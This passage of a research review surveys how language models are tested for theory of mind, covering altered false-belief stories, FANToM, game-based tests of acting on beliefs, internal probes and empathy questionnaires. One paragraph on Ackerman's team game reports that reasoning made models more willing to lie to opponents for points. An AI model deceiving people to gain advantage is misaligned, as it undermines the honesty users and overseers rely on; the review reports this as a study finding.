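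The argument is strong against the claim that a model has a fully general method, but weaker against the claim that it has some real but limited ability, because many people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Some of the altered stories also keep wording that points to the old answer. For example, the version with transparent containers still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could easily take as a hint that he is still mistaken.

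Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's changes into a dataset of 183 questions and added stories in which the character's belief is true. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 97.5 percent of the questions about the original moved-object stories correctly, but none when the containers were transparent or when "in" became "on". An older model, GPT-3 davinci-002, scored 66.7 and 71.4 percent on those two changes. This is consistent with GPT-4 having a stronger habit than GPT-3 of giving the standard answer, which would raise its score on standard stories and lower it on altered ones.

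Shapira and colleagues also proposed that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind. Many people would also lack it by that rule. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models still did significantly worse than people on these stories. But a change that looks trivial to its writer may not be trivial to other people.

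### How to alter a story fairly

Suppose Nadia finds a jar of screws labelled "tea" and reads the label. A tester could write four versions of this story that differ only in how they describe the jar. The last two columns of the table show how two shortcuts would perform.

| The jar | What Nadia thinks it holds | Shortcut: always name the label | Shortcut: name the contents if the story mentions glass |
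|---|---|---|---|
| Brown clay | Tea | Right | Right |
| Clear glass | Screws | Wrong | Right |
| Blue clay | Tea | Right | Right |
| Brown clay with a clear glass handle | Tea | Right | Wrong |

Each version changes one fact, so a wrong answer points to a particular cause. Two of the changes don't affect the right answer. They let a tester distinguish a model that understands what Nadia can see from one that gives a different answer whenever a story looks unusual. Both shortcuts get three of the four versions right, and 75 percent could look like good performance if scores were averaged. Kosinski's rule avoids this by giving credit only when every answer in a set is right.

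An altered task should stay as close as possible to the original's wording, including the length of the story and the order of the facts. Hu and colleagues explain that this matters more in text than in a puppet show because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so every added detail can seem like a clue. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive full of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and the new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" leads a reader to expect a confused character, so a model that answers "video" may have been following that cue.

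Testers also need to give people the same text and instructions. If only 60 percent of people think Nadia expects screws in the glass jar, a model that gets such items right 60 percent of the time has matched people, and the item may be badly written.

The items have to be new, because published ones can end up in training data. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of alterations for this reason, and admitted that even his eight examples would probably cause trouble for later researchers. Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away". They compare it to a multiplication program that looks up every answer in a table and adds each problem it fails to the table, so its scores keep rising although it never learns to multiply. New items do not fully solve this when a company runs the model on its own servers and can train it on the questions testers send. Hu and colleagues recommend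 testing open models, which stay the same once a researcher has downloaded them.

### Ten kinds of change

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, followed some of this advice. They wrote seven new false-belief scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each, which made 68 stories. They used templates to generate 16 questions per story, 1,088 in all. Many of these are control questions, for example about what a container really holds.

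Although their study is recent, Nickel and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B, Llama 3 70B and DBRX. They left out reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out steps before answering, because they wanted to control the format of the steps. Each model answered once directly and once after noting what the character believed at the end of every sentence. The table gives the six models' average accuracy and the change from the unaltered stories in percentage points. A model that guessed would score about 50 percent.

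| Change to the story | Direct answer | Difference | With written steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – | 89.6% | – |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | +4.3 | 77.1% | −12.5 |
| Unrelated details added | 66.7% | −0.5 | 78.6% | −11.0 |
| Object changes by itself | 55.7% | −11.5 | 43.6% | −46.0 |
| Character relies on a past pattern | 50.8% | −16.4 | 51.9% | −37.7 |
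| Character wrote the label or filled the container | 45.9% | −21.3 | 50.4% | −39.2 |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | −28.3 | 43.5% | −46.1 |
| Belief follows from someone's likes and dislikes | 37.6% | −29.6 | 25.5% | −64.1 |
| Known trickster gives information | 36.1% | −31.1 | 61.1% | −28.5 |
| Character cannot understand the label | 35.4% | −31.8 | 27.1% | −62.5 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | −34.3 | 24.2% | −65.4 |

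Unrelated details made almost no difference to the direct answers. Scores fell most when the change affected what the character could see or know. A score near 50 percent could come from guessing, but a model that is right only a quarter of the time has usually given the answer that would be correct in the unaltered story.

Writing out reasoning steps raised accuracy by 22 points on the unaltered stories and by 25 points on the stories with a trickster, but lowered it by 12 points when an object changed by itself or when the belief depended on someone's tastes. Over all the stories, the gain was only about four points. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the fact that a character cannot read, has less influence once the model has written several more steps. Correct steps correlated with correct answers in all six models, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.58, so the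 mistakes often began in the steps.

The scores for individual kinds of change are rough. The published percentages are consistent with 136 scored answers per model, two for each story, with at most 14 for any one kind. Mixtral's improvement on transparent containers, from 7 percent to 36 percent, therefore amounts to four more correct answers. Nickel and colleagues credit Llama 3 and DBRX with "limited" robustness because they reached 50 percent on at least five kinds of change. That threshold is low, since a model answering by coin toss would often reach it, and by the published figures Llama 2 and Mixtral reached it too.

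Some of the changes are also too large to count as perturbations. In one unaltered story, Esther finds a paper bag of sweets labelled "vegetables". In the version about likes and dislikes, she finds a gift box and shakes it, and the sound suggests chocolate truffles or licorice. The card says her parents are sure she will like the present, and she once told them she enjoys truffles but not licorice. The box contains licorice. The correct answer is that Esther expects truffles, but this is a different and harder puzzle than the original. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people on the stories, so it is unclear how much people's scores would also drop.

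### Reasoning models on newly written changes

De Haan and colleagues tested much newer models with new stories based on the principles behind seven of Ullman's eight alterations. They gave the test to their four reasoning models and to Claude with its reasoning switched off, asking two questions for each principle. An answer earned a full point if both it and the explanation were right, and half a point if it came close or if the model corrected itself when asked why.

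| Model | Altered container stories (of 8) | Character knows about the move (of 2) | Transparent containers, or "on" for "in", in moved-object stories (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The container stories include the transparent container and the unreadable label, which GPT-3.5 and most of the open models had failed. Reasoning models now answer nearly all of the container stories correctly. Claude also did clearly better with its reasoning on. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes because he would trust the label over his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had only just put the toys there.

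De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of ability. The comparison between Claude with reasoning on and off fits this view but cannot establish it, because Claude with reasoning off has still had the reasoning training, and the test has only 14 questions.

The models failed almost completely on the stories in the last column. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that the models fail because they cannot picture the room, where the flower would be in plain view. That may be part of the reason, but the same models had no trouble with transparency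 in the container stories. They may have recognized the familiar plot, in which someone leaves and comes back, and stopped checking the details. The question is also ambiguous, because Adu might well head for the chest as he opens the door and notice the flower a second later. De Haan and colleagues did not test their stories on people, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the stories rather than the models.

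De Haan and colleagues took results from another study, which tested slightly older reasoning models on a reworded set of stories about moved objects. These results show why true-belief controls are still necessary.

| Model | False belief correct | True belief correct | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 36.5 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 36 |
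| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |

The last column is the measure used earlier for the effect of the word "thinks". It shows how far the model's answers depend on what the character saw, provided each answer names one of the two places. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, got every false-belief question right but also reported a false belief in most of the stories where the character knew the truth. It followed the characters' knowledge better than GPT-4o, but by much less than its perfect false-belief score suggests. More reasoning did not always help. When the effort setting went from low to high, o3-mini's true-belief score fell from 65.5 to 28.5 percent, while o1's rose from 37 to 49 percent.

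### What a failure shows

A model that gets an altered story wrong may be unable to follow beliefs, or it may have failed on something else in the story. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the point at which models go wrong in 14 altered stories where a character finds a see-through container with a false label. They added one missing inference at a time to each story and collected 20 answers to each version. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

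| What the story states | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% | 22% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% | 19% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 20% | 19% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% | 37% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 36% | 33% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% | 54% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% | – |
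| Anna looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% | – |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so misunderstanding the word was probably not the problem. Stating that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 did well only when the story also stated that she recognizes what is inside.

The last two rows rule out simpler explanations for this jump. The extra text between the false label and the question doesn't explain it, because the version in which Anna recognizes what the label says is just as long, and GPT-4 scored only 27 percent on it. Mentioning Anna's mind isn't enough by itself either, because "visualizes" also mentions her mind and helped much less. The improvement appeared in 13 of the 14 stories, so a lucky change of wording is unlikely.

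Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, since it could use the added information in stories that were no closer to the published ones. They also accept that its ability was not robust, and this conclusion has stronger support. Telling the model that Anna recognizes what is inside almost gives away the answer. GPT-4 could apply that information, but it failed to work out that someone who looks at a glass jar will know what it contains. That inference is a basic part of theory of mind, so GPT-4 lacked part of the ability and not just a fact about plastic.

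Hu and colleagues call such extra requirements auxiliary demands. An altered story may test knowledge of materials, memory for a long text or the ability to keep many characters apart, as well as any reasoning about beliefs. These demands also affect children, who pass simplified false-belief tasks earlier than the standard one. As models improve, testers have to write harder stories to make them fail, and harder stories usually add more of these demands. Hu and colleagues therefore ask testers to list the demands and include controls that measure them separately. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same idea with a tool that checks the model's record of events in the story. If the errors disappear once that record is right, the benchmark was mostly testing reading and keeping track of events, while any errors that remain are better evidence that the model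 has trouble with beliefs.

Ullman's position had become more cautious by the 2025 paper with Hu and Sosa. The three argue that much of the dispute comes from two different ideas of what it means to have theory of mind. Write A for what someone is seen to do, M for the mental state that people infer from it, and M′ for the one that the model infers:

M = f(A), M′ = f′(A)

A model can be said to have theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people, or only if it also reaches them by the same kind of computation. High scores on standard tests support the claim that models match people's answers. Failures on altered stories count mainly against the claim that they share people's computation, because these failures suggest that the models reached their earlier answers in some other way. Both sets of results can therefore be correct.

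Hu and colleagues prefer the second view. They imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches the dot. The engineer builds a robot that raises its arm whenever it detects red. The robot passes without recognizing itself, but the test may still be good for children.

Researchers have not settled what computation people use to understand other minds. Some psychologists think that people reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Others think that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or that they respond directly to visible cues. Until researchers identify the human computation, they cannot say that a model fails to match it. For predicting what a model will do, its computation matters mainly because it affects behavior in untested cases. A lookup table gives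 the same answers as a real method of multiplication for every problem in the table, but it cannot answer problems outside it. A wide range of well-controlled alterations to the tasks can detect this kind of difference without a theory of how people understand other minds.

How much a failure matters also depends on how the model is used. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer whose product could cause emotional or physical harm may want the strictest test, with no allowance for extra demands. If an assistant misjudges what a patient knows about a prescription, it makes little difference to the patient whether the cause was poor reasoning about beliefs or a poor grasp of packaging.

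### One conversation and several questions

Instead of changing the story, a tester can keep it and change the question. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, did this with 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the entire conversation and then answers several types of question about what each person knows:

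- what breed Kailey would think the dog is, as a free answer and as a choice between two options
- which of the people present know the correct answer, as a list and as a yes-or-no question about each person
- which of them know that the dog is a golden retriever, again as a list and as yes-or-no questions

All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda spoke. A model that correctly says Kailey doesn't know the breed, but then lists her among those who do, has not kept a consistent record of what she heard. The strict score therefore counts a set of questions only if every answer is right. The version of the score used to compare models with people leaves out the free-form answer.

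A 2026 rerun of FANToM tested four newer models, and all scored above 60 percent on this measure. The table also includes scores that De Haan and colleagues reprinted for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Year of release | All questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.1% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 67.4% |
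| People | – | 87.5% |

The other three models in the rerun were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers have released newer models since then, which may score higher than 67.4 percent. Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored at most 1.9 percent.

The rows come from separate runs. The rerun used 174 of the 870 question sets, sampled to keep the same mix of difficulty and length. It also used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to grade the answers, whereas the original used word matching and text similarity. Some of the rise since 2023 may come from the change in grading, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 55 points, especially since o1-preview had already reached 44 percent in the earlier run.

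The size of the remaining gap is much less certain. The human score comes from graduate students in computer science, who got 28 of 32 sets right (87.5 percent). If the sets are independent, the true gap between people and GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 3 to about 30 points. The students also had an easier task, because they answered three questions per set while a model had to get five types right. Kim and colleagues did not ask them the yes-or-no questions, which they thought would be redundant. If errors were independent, a model would need about 92 percent accuracy on each of five types to reach 67.4 percent, and people would need about 96 percent on each of three to reach 87.5. These figures are rough, like the similar estimate for Kosinski's tasks, but they show how strict scoring can turn a modest difference into a large one.

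The individual mistakes suggest that models fail in more than one way. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story, so it clearly failed to separate what he knew from what it had read. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in another conversation and left someone off a list because he had not explicitly confirmed what he had just heard. GPT-4 similarly tended not to commit to an answer on the faux pas test. Models generally did better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well at both.

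At least one answer in FANToM's key is doubtful. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Nina enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition, because she was not there when he described it. The model answered that Collin thinks she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That reading is at least as good as the key's, and arguably more careful. A language model from 2022 wrote the conversations, and the mix-up over names may simply be its error. Kim and colleagues had people check the multiple-choice answers and removed about 8.6 percent of the question sets as faulty, but the checkers missed this one. Nobody has counted how many others they missed, so a model could lose points for reading a conversation more closely than they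 did.

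## Testing whether models act on what they infer about others

False-belief tests, whether standard or altered, end with a question about a character. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who answers correctly would also act on the answer. For example, someone who realizes that Sally will look in the basket and wants to help her will tell her that Anne has moved the marble. A language model may answer correctly and still act as if Sally knew where the marble was, so some researchers now test what models do as well as what they predict.

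### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, and not functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behavior to that agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the "knowing-doing gap".

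Their main example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. A win earns one point, a tie earns nothing and a loss costs one point. A player who always answers with paper earns 100 points. A player who uses the three moves equally often wins, ties and loses about a third of the rounds each, and ends up with about zero. Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the total payoff that a player forgoes:

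regret = Σ (payoff of the best reply − payoff received)

In the experiment, the opponent picked one move at random and kept repeating it. The table converts the published regrets into points per 100 rounds. The last row shows the result for a simple learning program that records past moves and payoffs in a table.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Points if it had acted on its predictions | Points earned |
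|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 95 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 88 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 95 | 46 |
| Learning program | 97.4% | 96 | 92 |

If Llama 2 70B had always played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have scored only about five points below the maximum over 100 rounds, whereas the moves it actually chose left it 97 points below. The five-point estimate comes from 3.2 wrong predictions at an average of 1.5 points each. If the opponent plays rock and the model predicts scissors, the best reply to its prediction is rock, which ties and scores one point less than a win. If it predicts paper, the best reply is scissors, which loses and scores two points less.

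After an opponent has played rock 50 times in a row, paper is nearly certain to win, and the small risk of a trap doesn't justify mixing the three moves instead. Playing them equally often at random is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this suits a contest between ideal players, but most people and programs are not ideal players. The researchers also found large gaps in a cooperative game and in the prisoner's dilemma, so the problem is not limited to competition.

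The accuracy of about 97 percent may overstate how much the models inferred, though. The researchers got the predictions by having each model continue a written record of the game, and any program that continues patterns will follow a long run of "rock" with another "rock". When they asked Mixtral for the prediction as a question instead, its accuracy fell to 59.6 percent. When Mixtral reasoned in writing first, its accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, no better than guessing. When they asked for both the prediction and the move as questions, the gap between the points Mixtral could have earned by acting on its predictions and the points it earned shrank from 49 to about 28.

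A model may also play poorly because it plans poorly. Riemer and colleagues checked this by telling a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's next move. The model still gave up 24 points per 100 rounds, or 15 when the prompt stressed maximizing the payoff. Removing the payoff table from that second prompt reduced the loss to 10. These losses can't come from misunderstanding the opponent, and the researchers conclude that the main cause is difficulty with long prompts.

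They reply that anyone who lets a model make decisions needs good decisions, and that accurate predictions don't guarantee them. They accept that predictions may be enough when a person makes the decisions. This is a good reason to test functional theory of mind before giving a model more freedom to act. It also means that a low functional score is weak evidence about theory of mind unless the researchers have tested planning separately.

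A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern. It gave up only seven points per 100 rounds, one fewer than the learning program, although it predicted 64 percent of the opponent's moves. It had evidently found a good reply to a repetitive opponent without being able to predict that opponent reliably when asked. Against a partner that copied the model's previous move, it gave up 91 points.

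A model can also achieve low regret while treating its partner badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does in that round. The best reply to a partner who always cooperates is therefore to defect every time. A model that keeps cooperating with such a partner gets a bad functional score, even if it understands the partner well.

### Mary and the moldy chips

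*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for a similar gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. Gu and colleagues later added newer models, including GPT-5.

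| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

In another story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbor sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because its reasoning covered what would be safest but not how the neighbor could know about the snake.

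Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped much more than asking it to reason. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67 to 97 percent on behavior and from 25 to 84 percent on judgment. The model could apply the answer when reminded, so its main problem had been failing to retrieve it. GPT-4o improved to 83 percent on behavior but only 42 percent on judgment, so it had some other difficulty as well.

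The size of the gap is hard to interpret because, as in the original faux pas test, the right answers never change. The main character is always unaware, and her action is always reasonable. Llama 3.2 1B scored 92 percent on awareness while the larger 3B version scored 62, perhaps because the smaller model tends to answer "no". The low scores on judgment could likewise come from a tendency to call any action that ends badly unreasonable. SimpleToM can't rule out these tendencies because it has no true-belief stories, in which Mary has seen the mold.

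The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying moldy chips seems like a bad idea to someone who knows about the mold. However, Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time.

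Predicting that Mary will pay is still literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model only says what somebody else will do. SimpleToM therefore shows that a model's answers to two kinds of question can contradict each other, but it doesn't test how the model would behave toward Mary.

### A game of asking, telling and passing

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), the model plays a game in which its score depends on acting on who knows what. The model is player A, on a team with B, and C and D form the other team. It reads a description of people who move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room, and then learns which player will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, A can ask someone about a container or tell someone what is in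 it, with a half-point penalty for either, or pass with no penalty.

Suppose B leaves the room, D replaces the apple in the bag with a ball, and B must then name the contents. If A tells B about the ball, their team earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. If A passes, B says "apple" and the team earns nothing. If B had stayed and watched, telling would still earn 0.5 points, but passing would earn a full point. The best move therefore depends on what B knows. Because Ackerman balanced the situations, a player who always makes the same move gets only half of them right.

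Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, both with and without written reasoning before they made a choice. The table shows the results without written reasoning. The averages are for seven models that had at least partly succeeded, and the last column shows how those seven did when a plain list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story.

| What the model has to recognize | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of seven models | Average with the list |
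|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information is out of date | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether its teammate's information is out of date | 98.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 98.3% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 78.0% | 54.0% | 60.9% | 76.6% |

Ten people, recruited through online groups about AI alignment, did well on all four tasks. Ackerman used their scores only to check that the tasks were clear, since the ten were probably unusually attentive. Some recent models matched them at tracking what others knew, even without written reasoning. Ackerman writes that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task without written reasoning, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which chose correctly 90 percent of the time when its teammate's information might be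 out of date.

Models did much better when they reasoned in writing. The best then came close to full marks on all four tasks, and several reached human level at recognizing their own ignorance, where no model had done much better than chance without written reasoning. Reasoning also made models more willing and better able to lie to opponents when a lie would gain points, although the newest versions from the leading developers lied less than earlier ones.

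The scoring of the self-knowledge task is open to question. In a typical case, C puts an apple in the box, and the model's character leaves while the others stay behind. Ackerman counts asking B as correct, because somebody may have moved the apple. But asking B guarantees only half a point, while passing and answering "apple" earns a full point with probability *p*, the chance that the apple is still there:

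asking: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5  passing: *p* × 1 = *p*

Asking is better only when *p* is below one half, so a player who thinks the apple probably hasn't moved should pass, even if they know it might have.

A control experiment partly addresses this objection. Ackerman asked six of the models whether they knew for certain what the container held, which removed any reason to gamble. They were right 61.5 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right only 52.5 percent of the time. The models therefore do seem to be weak at judging their own knowledge, although the game alone could not have established this.

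The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence of a gap between inference and action. The six models were right 99.7 percent of the time when asked what their teammate falsely believed. Yet in the game, most of the capable models did only a little better than chance when they had to act on whether a teammate's belief was true or false. They often paid to tell teammates what the teammates already knew. A trained habit of being informative could contribute to this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same models planned well enough to usually pass correctly when they had the list of who knew what.

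The models probably did not succeed by memorizing answers. Distinctive phrases from the game are rare or absent in four public collections of training text with about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For models that did not write out their reasoning, adding irrelevant events to the stories had little effect on scores. Adding changes in what people knew or believed lowered those models' scores, as expected if they were tracking the changes.

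### One theory of mind or several separate habits

People can predict someone's actions from their beliefs and desires, and can also infer beliefs and desires from actions. If Jason likes oranges and thinks they are in the basket, we expect him to go to the basket. If he walks past a nearby box to reach the basket, we infer that he wants something he thinks is there. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers come from a single causal model linking beliefs, desires and actions. They ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

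In one set of problems, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or from a basket about 50 steps away. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of what the character likes, what the character believes each container holds and what each actually holds. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a set of rules that accounted for beliefs, desires and distance. The test was fairly easy, though, because the box was the right answer in 85 percent of cases.

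They then turned the same problems into choices between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in 90. The two settings match case by case, so a model with a general theory of mind should give matching answers. Across the settings, GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.78 for inferences about beliefs, but only 0.48 for predictions of actions and 0.18 for inferences about desires.

Finally, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o's inferences about mental states were consistent with its predictions of actions. If it infers from Jason's walk that he likes oranges and expects to find them in the basket, it should predict that someone with this desire and belief will walk to the basket. GPT-4o fell short on this lenient test and on a stricter one that compared the probabilities it gave to different mental states with those implied by its action predictions.

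GPT-4o's inconsistency is the stronger result, because that test compares the model only with itself in a single setting. The comparison between settings is less fair, because waiting 85 minutes for a film is a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps, and a sensible person might accept one and not the other. Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably lowered GPT-4o's agreement with their rules. They deliberately didn't use people as the standard, so they have no evidence that people would come close to the perfect correlation they expected. They suspected that other models would do equally badly, but they tested only GPT-4o.

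### Choosing the same word and predicting the next action

Two newer designs make it harder to succeed by recognizing a familiar plot. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players look for a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Two copies of a model play people with different professions and try to pick the same word from a list of four. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

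| What the players know | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the other models made the expected choice in about 20 to 30 percent of games, usually because the player who knew didn't account for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even then they succeeded in only about 10 to 30 percent of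 games. Gemini also struggled without that instruction. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6 percent.

Some of the models' written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly but still ended in a mismatch. More often, the models confused their own knowledge with their partner's or ignored the prompt's description of who knew what, so most failures began in the inference rather than the action.

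These results are provisional. There were ten word lists, so one game changes a model's score for a given situation and prompt by ten percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the lists, so its own associations helped decide which words counted as typical of a profession. Rocca and colleagues plan to test people but have not yet done so, and it is uncertain whether a human tailor and surgeon who know nothing about each other would settle on "bicycle".

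*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) uses 448 stories told in text, pictures or video. The model reads or watches a scene and chooses a character's most likely next action from six options. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the Sally–Anne story, someone moves a woman's mug while she is looking away.

Fei and Zhao compared direct answers with a staged procedure in which the model first describes the physical scene and everyone's mental states, then works out what the character can perceive, and then predicts what would follow from each of the six actions. Finally, it scores each outcome for physical plausibility, fit with the character's beliefs and goals, and social appropriateness. The full procedure gave the best results for all eight models tested, and removing the mental states lowered every model's score. The benefit was largest in scenes between people.

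People still did better than the models. To find out why, Fei and Zhao replaced the models' intermediate descriptions with correct ones, and traced most of the remaining gap to the stage where a model predicts how an action will change the situation. This fits the results from SimpleToM and Ackerman's game, where models also did better once the relevant mental states were written down.

The score for social appropriateness complicates the comparison, because people don't always act appropriately. A procedure that favors polite actions may be better at recommending what a character should do than at predicting what an angry character will do. The task also tests only predictions of what someone else will do, so, like SimpleToM, it doesn't show how a model itself would act.

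### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A wrong choice doesn't show whether a model failed to infer what the other player believed or inferred it and didn't use it. Asking the model what the other player believed is an imperfect check, because the question may prompt an inference the model would not otherwise have made. The models in Ackerman's study, for example, might have identified a teammate's false belief only because they were asked about it.

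Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether a character's belief is true. Ackerman cites *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) as evidence that probes can identify belief states. If a probe found the teammate's belief when a model chose to tell or pass, a wrong choice would suggest that the model had failed to use the information. If well-trained probes found nothing, it would be more likely that the model had failed to infer the belief, although it might have stored the belief in a form the probes could not read.

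Even if a probe can predict a character's belief from a model's internal activity, that doesn't show that the model uses this information. The probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies a false belief, such as a sentence about someone leaving the room. Testing it on stories with different wording, including true-belief stories in which the character also leaves, would help rule this out. The model might still carry the information without relying on it, so researchers also have to change the internal activity and see whether the model's choices change as expected.

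In their experiment on the word "thinks", Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed OLMo 2's internal activity, but the change shifted the model's general tendency to expect characters to be mistaken, rather than its record of what a particular character had seen. In Ackerman's game, convincing evidence would be one internal change that makes the model tell B about the ball when B missed the swap, and another that makes it pass when B saw the swap, with neither affecting what the model reports about the bag.

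## Reading questionnaires in which models rate their own empathy

Some researchers ask the model to describe itself instead of testing it with stories or games. They use self-report scales that psychologists wrote for people, such as the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and the Empathy Quotient, or ask how willing the model would be to help someone. Unlike ability tests, these questions have no right answers and aim to measure what someone is usually like. A high score is good evidence of a model's disposition only if the model describes itself accurately.

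### What an answer draws on

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, from Davis's *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* (1980), includes the statement "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." People rate it from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well).

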